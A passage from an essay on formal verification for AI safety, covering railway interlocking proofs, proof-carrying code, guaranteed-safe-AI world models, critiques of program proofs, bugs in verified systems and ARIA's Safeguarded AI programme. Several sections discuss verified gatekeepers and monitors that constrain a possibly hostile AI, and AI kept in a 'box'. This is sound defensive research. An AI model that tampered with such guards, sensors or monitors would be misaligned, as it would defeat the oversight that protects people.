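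The station's data therefore play the same role as a customer's Cedar policy, and here the proof is about the data. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that uses automated provers and solvers to check such data against safety properties. SafeCap reads the data as signalling engineers write them and reports problems in the engineers' own notation. Over two years, it verified 26 main-line interlockings from several suppliers and design offices. This is evidence that the method works on real installations, but it does not show how many accidents the method has prevented.

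Signalling also has an advantage over most company policies because European bodies have worked to agree on common principles and rules. Engineers can check different stations against similar requirements, while each Cedar customer has to decide what its own policy should guarantee. Even so, the railways used SafeCap only as an advisory tool to find errors earlier, and kept their manual checks and tests.

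## Whether safe deployment requires proof

The railways treat SafeCap's proofs as advice. Some AI researchers want a stricter rule for dangerous systems, under which nobody may run one until somebody has proved it safe. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only finitely many cases.
2. An attacker or a rare event will sooner or later find a harmful case that the tests missed.
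3. A proof covers every case.
4. It is possible to prove logic-based systems correct.
5. So critical systems should be logic-based, or have logic-based guards, and their builders should prove them correct before anyone relies on them.

### Proof-carrying code and world models

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply the argument to AI that may become more intelligent than people. They argue that no such system, however capable, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be very short. A complete checker for the proof system MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python.

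Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to physical devices. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would contain tamper-resistant electronics that block any action without proof that it obeys the rules. They expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Other AI systems would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

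In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) ask for a quantitative guarantee, which can be weaker than certainty, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the specification states what the system must achieve or avoid, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover all effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, include more possible outcomes than can actually occur.

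As an example, suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a tank 200 cm deep, and a guard with a single rule can override it:

```
close_valve :- reading(R), R >= 185.
```

In the world model, the water rises by at most 2 cm per second, the sensor is wrong by at most 3 cm, the guard reads it every second, and the valve closes within 4 seconds. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The proof starts from the last reading below 185 cm, when the true level was below 188 cm. The next reading comes one second later and the valve needs up to four more seconds to close, so the water rises by at most another 10 cm and stays below 198 cm.

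The proof doesn't depend on the AI system's decisions, so it holds for any AI system, even a hostile one, as long as that system can't tamper with the guard, the sensor or the valve. The argument is attractive mainly because people can prove something useful about a one-rule guard without understanding the neural network behind it.

### What attackers find, and what a missing proof means

AI has made the second premise more convincing. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) cites a January report by the company AISLE that it had discovered 12 out of 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI-assisted searches also found several faults in Lean's kernel within weeks.

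Testing has improved too. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* repeats a rule of thumb that such tests give 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. Nobody measured these numbers, but the advice seems sensible for a program that faces no attackers. An attacker looks for the cases that the tests missed. In Cedar, for example, six hours of random tests a day never triggered the fault in the group operator.

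Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. The conclusion is correct for a completely described computer, but the proof may be far too long to find, so failing to find one is little evidence of a flaw.

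A physical system may be safe even when its safety can't be proved from its world model. If we delete the limit on the inflow from the tank's world model, we can no longer prove that the tank is safe, because the remaining assumptions allow the water to rise faster than the valve can close. The real tank may still be safe, but those assumptions are too weak to guarantee it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

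Program proofs are nearly as old as electronic computers. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, recalls that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948. The best-known attack on the practice came three decades later, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that such proofs could never matter as much as proofs in mathematics.

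De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to others, reuse it and correct its mistakes. They argued that nobody does this for program proofs, which are long and dull. They added that real programs constantly change and have complicated specifications. In their parable, a programmer gives 20,000 lines of code to an automatic verifier, and however often he changes the code, the answer is "NOT VERIFIED". They predicted that the verifier would never give any other answer.

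Formal verification has succeeded on the seL4 microkernel and on complete database engines. A proof assistant's kernel also checks the steps of a proof far more thoroughly than a human reader does, so people can trust the result without reading the whole proof.

Mechanical checking only partly answers the objection about readers. People no longer have to read the proof, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement, since a kernel will also accept a proof of a worthless version of Goldbach's conjecture. The kernel itself also needs scrutiny. People come to trust it by using it, attacking it, repairing it and writing rival kernels, a social process much like the one that De Millo and colleagues described.

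The paper has drawn strong reactions since it was published. One reader, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he could not recall a single case in which a correctness proof would have helped. He distinguished ordinary bugs from errors in the specification, which a proof assumes is correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting on his own *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it presented only two choices, ignoring verification altogether or believing its most naive supporters. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

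### Abstract programs and physical machines

A different objection concerns the third premise. In *Program verification*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no theorem can guarantee the physical events that a program causes when it runs on a computer. Fetzer concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

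One angry response, *Editorial Process Verification*, said that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal, because verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is a logical truth, every real program meets it, and the proof takes a single step. But a specification that every program meets gives no protection, so this proof provides no useful guarantee.

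A better reply is that a proof about a physical system has the form "if these assumptions hold, the tank doesn't overflow". Fetzer is right that logic can't stop a valve from jamming. But engineers can learn from the proof that the valve must close within 4 seconds, which they can test every month, and that its colour doesn't matter. The third premise needs rewording because a proof covers every case in which its assumptions hold.

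### When the model does not fit the world

In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after its signals bounced off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks what difference a proof of the warning system's correctness would have made. A proof would have checked the program against its designers' model of the sky. If that model left out the moon, the program could match it perfectly and still mistake the moon for missiles.

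The tank has the same weakness. If a storm makes the water rise 5 cm per second, the water can reach 213 cm before the valve closes, even though the proof contains no mistake. Stating the assumption helps only if somebody reads it and thinks of storms. Smith's objection is harder to answer than Fetzer's because engineers can test the assumptions they have written down but may not realise they have left something out.

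Many proposals for AI safety need much larger models than the tank. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain data about starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proposals like the DNA synthesiser that requires a proof of safety would need quantum chemistry as well as something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

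Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for its specification. A synthesiser could reject every sequence not on an approved list, and proving that it does this requires no biology. But it would also reject harmless new sequences, and biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list. So Dickson's objection is strong against a proof that a new molecule is harmless, but much weaker against a proof that a machine makes only approved ones.

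Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with easier ones. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That requirement may be easy to write in logic, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the designers must also decide what to assume an attacker can do.

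AI could learn the world model from data, but Yu (2026) concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and later updates can preserve them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error they can measure, together with a simpler symbolic version for proofs. The theorem could then include the measured error, just as it includes the sensor's 3 cm. This is still a research proposal, and an error measured in dry weather may be much larger in a storm.

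### How verified systems have failed in practice

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act as one even if messages get lost. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers, and others caused wrong results.

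The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols at the centre of the proofs and found none. Faria (2017), quoting the paper in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports that the bugs they did find were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system.

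A specification can go wrong by leaving something open. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention the question of whether a server may carry out the same request twice. Suppose a customer sends a payment, the reply gets lost and the customer's computer sends the payment again. If the specification doesn't forbid a second execution, a server that satisfies it may charge the customer twice.

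The study supports the case for proof but also limits it. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the bugs were in parts that the proofs assumed were correct. Those parts are therefore good targets for tests, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues then built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. For comparison, they sampled known bug reports from unverified distributed systems and did find protocol bugs there. This suggests that the proofs prevented such bugs, though reports from other systems can't show how many.

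The Csmith compiler tests had a comparison group and gave a similar result. Csmith found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, but only a few in CompCert, all in parts that the proof did not cover. In 2026, tests of a verified program also exposed a fault outside its proof, the Lean runtime fault that kirancodes described. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked.

Proving a design correct gives less protection than proving the code correct. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* notes that the formal specification of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, covers only the core of the protocol, and that programmers still make mistakes when they turn it into production code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Cedar's developers had the same experience with their Lean model and Rust code.

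The US defence research agency DARPA has the most impressive evidence from deliberate attacks. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA used seL4 and other verified software to protect vehicles such as quadcopters and helicopters. In one trial, the attackers started with control of an unverified part of a vehicle's software and still couldn't break out of it. But such a trial is a finite test, with the same limits as any other.

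DARPA (2025) says that "nothing works better than formal methods" for protecting systems against cyberattack, and that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all US military systems. The vehicle trials make the first claim plausible, but the second covers far more than those trials tested. The 16 bugs also show that a proof can leave much of a system's behavior uncovered.

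### Where guaranteed safe AI stands

Dalrymple had the chance to put the idea into practice at ARIA, which backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the original aim in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Such demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", similar to the guard on the tank but for far more complex tasks.

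The plan changed because general AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

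ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason shows that such guarantees are technically impossible. But the programme has stopped trying to change how the world deploys AI, and now aims mainly to protect important software from attackers who also have AI. A newsletter that had reported on "Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI" also changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, and its author now concentrates on keeping AI in a secure "box".

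In its current phase, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the projects run in eight-week sprints so that their goals can be adjusted as AI advances. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline at the end of October 2026. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA describes the eight projects as tests of whether this kind of protection is practical at scale, but they are too recent to have settled the question.

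### How much cheaper proof has become

AI has reduced the cost of some proofs. Verifying seL4 took people many years of work, whereas Lao and Trummer's agents produced a verified database engine for less than $3,000. The two projects are too different to show how much cheaper proof has become in general.

Galois, a formal methods company, says that earlier benchmarks for AI-written proofs relied too much on toy examples and missed difficulties such as concurrency, where several processes run at once. With ARIA's support, it is developing a more realistic benchmark called Metron.

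*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles besides cost: suitable tools may not exist, and organisations may not adopt the verified code. AI may make specifications and proofs cheaper to write, but large projects and slow-moving organisations will probably remain difficult for some time. As proofs get cheaper, people will spend a larger share of their time on specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases.

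Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but doesn't accept them as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who use only such tools would lose out to competitors with generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid this disadvantage by turning neural networks into verified code that performs just as well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so for now the fourth premise supports putting proved guards around AI much more strongly than it supports replacing AI with proved programs.

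### Proof as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A proof can be part of it, alongside tests, inspections and monitoring. For the water tank, the engineers might list these assumptions, with an estimate of how likely each is to fail within a year:

| Assumption | Evidence beforehand | Check in operation | Yearly chance of failure |
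|---|---|---|---|
| Water rises at most 2 cm per second | pump rating, flow records | compare successive readings | 0.1% |
| Sensor is wrong by at most 3 cm | calibration | compare with a second sensor | 0.2% |
| Valve closes within 4 seconds | trials at the factory | monthly test | 0.5% |
| Guard reads every second and applies its rule | proof about the software | watchdog timer | 0.001% |

The tank can overflow only if at least one assumption fails, so the chance of an overflow is at most the sum of the assumptions' individual chances of failing, about 0.8% a year. This limit holds even if the failures are related, for example because a storm also damages the sensor. A better valve could halve the risk, while further proofs about the software would hardly change it.

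This calculation fails if someone is attacking the system. An attacker who knows about a fault can trigger it today, even if random inputs would trigger it only once in a million years. The case for proof is therefore strongest for software that attackers can reach, especially if it is small and has a clear specification. Even for such software, ARIA doesn't rely on proof alone. In its call for cybersecurity projects, it asks for proofs under stated assumptions about the attacker and also has a separate team attack the result.

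Monitoring can detect storms that the assumptions left out. If the assumptions about the tank hold, the sensor's readings can rise by at most 16 cm in five seconds, 10 cm for the water and 3 cm for the error at each end. If a storm raises the water by 5 cm per second, the readings rise by at least 19 cm in that time. An alarm that responds to any five-second rise above 16 cm would therefore detect the storm within five seconds and never go off while the assumptions hold. Ammann's programme includes this kind of monitoring. It also includes designs that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together. For the tank, the backup could be a second valve that closes when the alarm sounds.

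A safety case can also create false confidence, because the percentages in the table are estimates and the table omits any assumption that nobody thought of. Regulators and customers who didn't produce the proof also need good reason to believe that it describes the actual system, and Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem. For example, if a technician later raises the tank's threshold from 185 to 195 cm to store more water, the old proof is still valid, but it no longer describes the tank, where the water can now reach 208 cm.
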